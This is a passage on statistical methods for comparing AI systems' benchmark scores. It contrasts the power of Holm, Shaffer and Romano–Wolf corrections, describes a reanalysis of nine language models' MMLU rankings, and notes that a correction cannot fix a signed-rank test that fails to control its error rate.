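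Other corrections have slightly more power than Holm's method. Shaffer's method uses the fact that some combinations of null hypotheses can't be true together. For example, if agents A and B differ, a third agent can't be equal to both. The Romano–Wolf method resamples all the comparisons at once and uses the correlation between them. In Arawjo's simulations on scores between 0 and 1, the chance of separating the best system from all the others was 40.5% with Holm's method, 41.6% with Shaffer's and 41.5% with Romano–Wolf. Holm's method is easier to explain, and its power was about one percentage point lower.

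Adjusted p-values are also easy to overinterpret. Chandrahas reanalysed nine language models' published scores on MMLU, a set of 14,042 exam questions, and corrected for all 36 pairs. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were not significant. All three had an adjusted p-value of 0.065 because Holm's third step raised the smaller values to match the largest. The analysis was unpaired because the models' answers to individual questions weren't public, and a paired analysis might have separated more of the models.

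Urbano points out that no correction can fix a test that doesn't control its error rate. In the earlier example, B gains 0.1 on 90% of tasks and loses 0.9 on the rest. With 50 tasks and the Bonferroni threshold for 55 comparisons, the signed-rank test would still give a significant result in B's favor in about three samples out of four.
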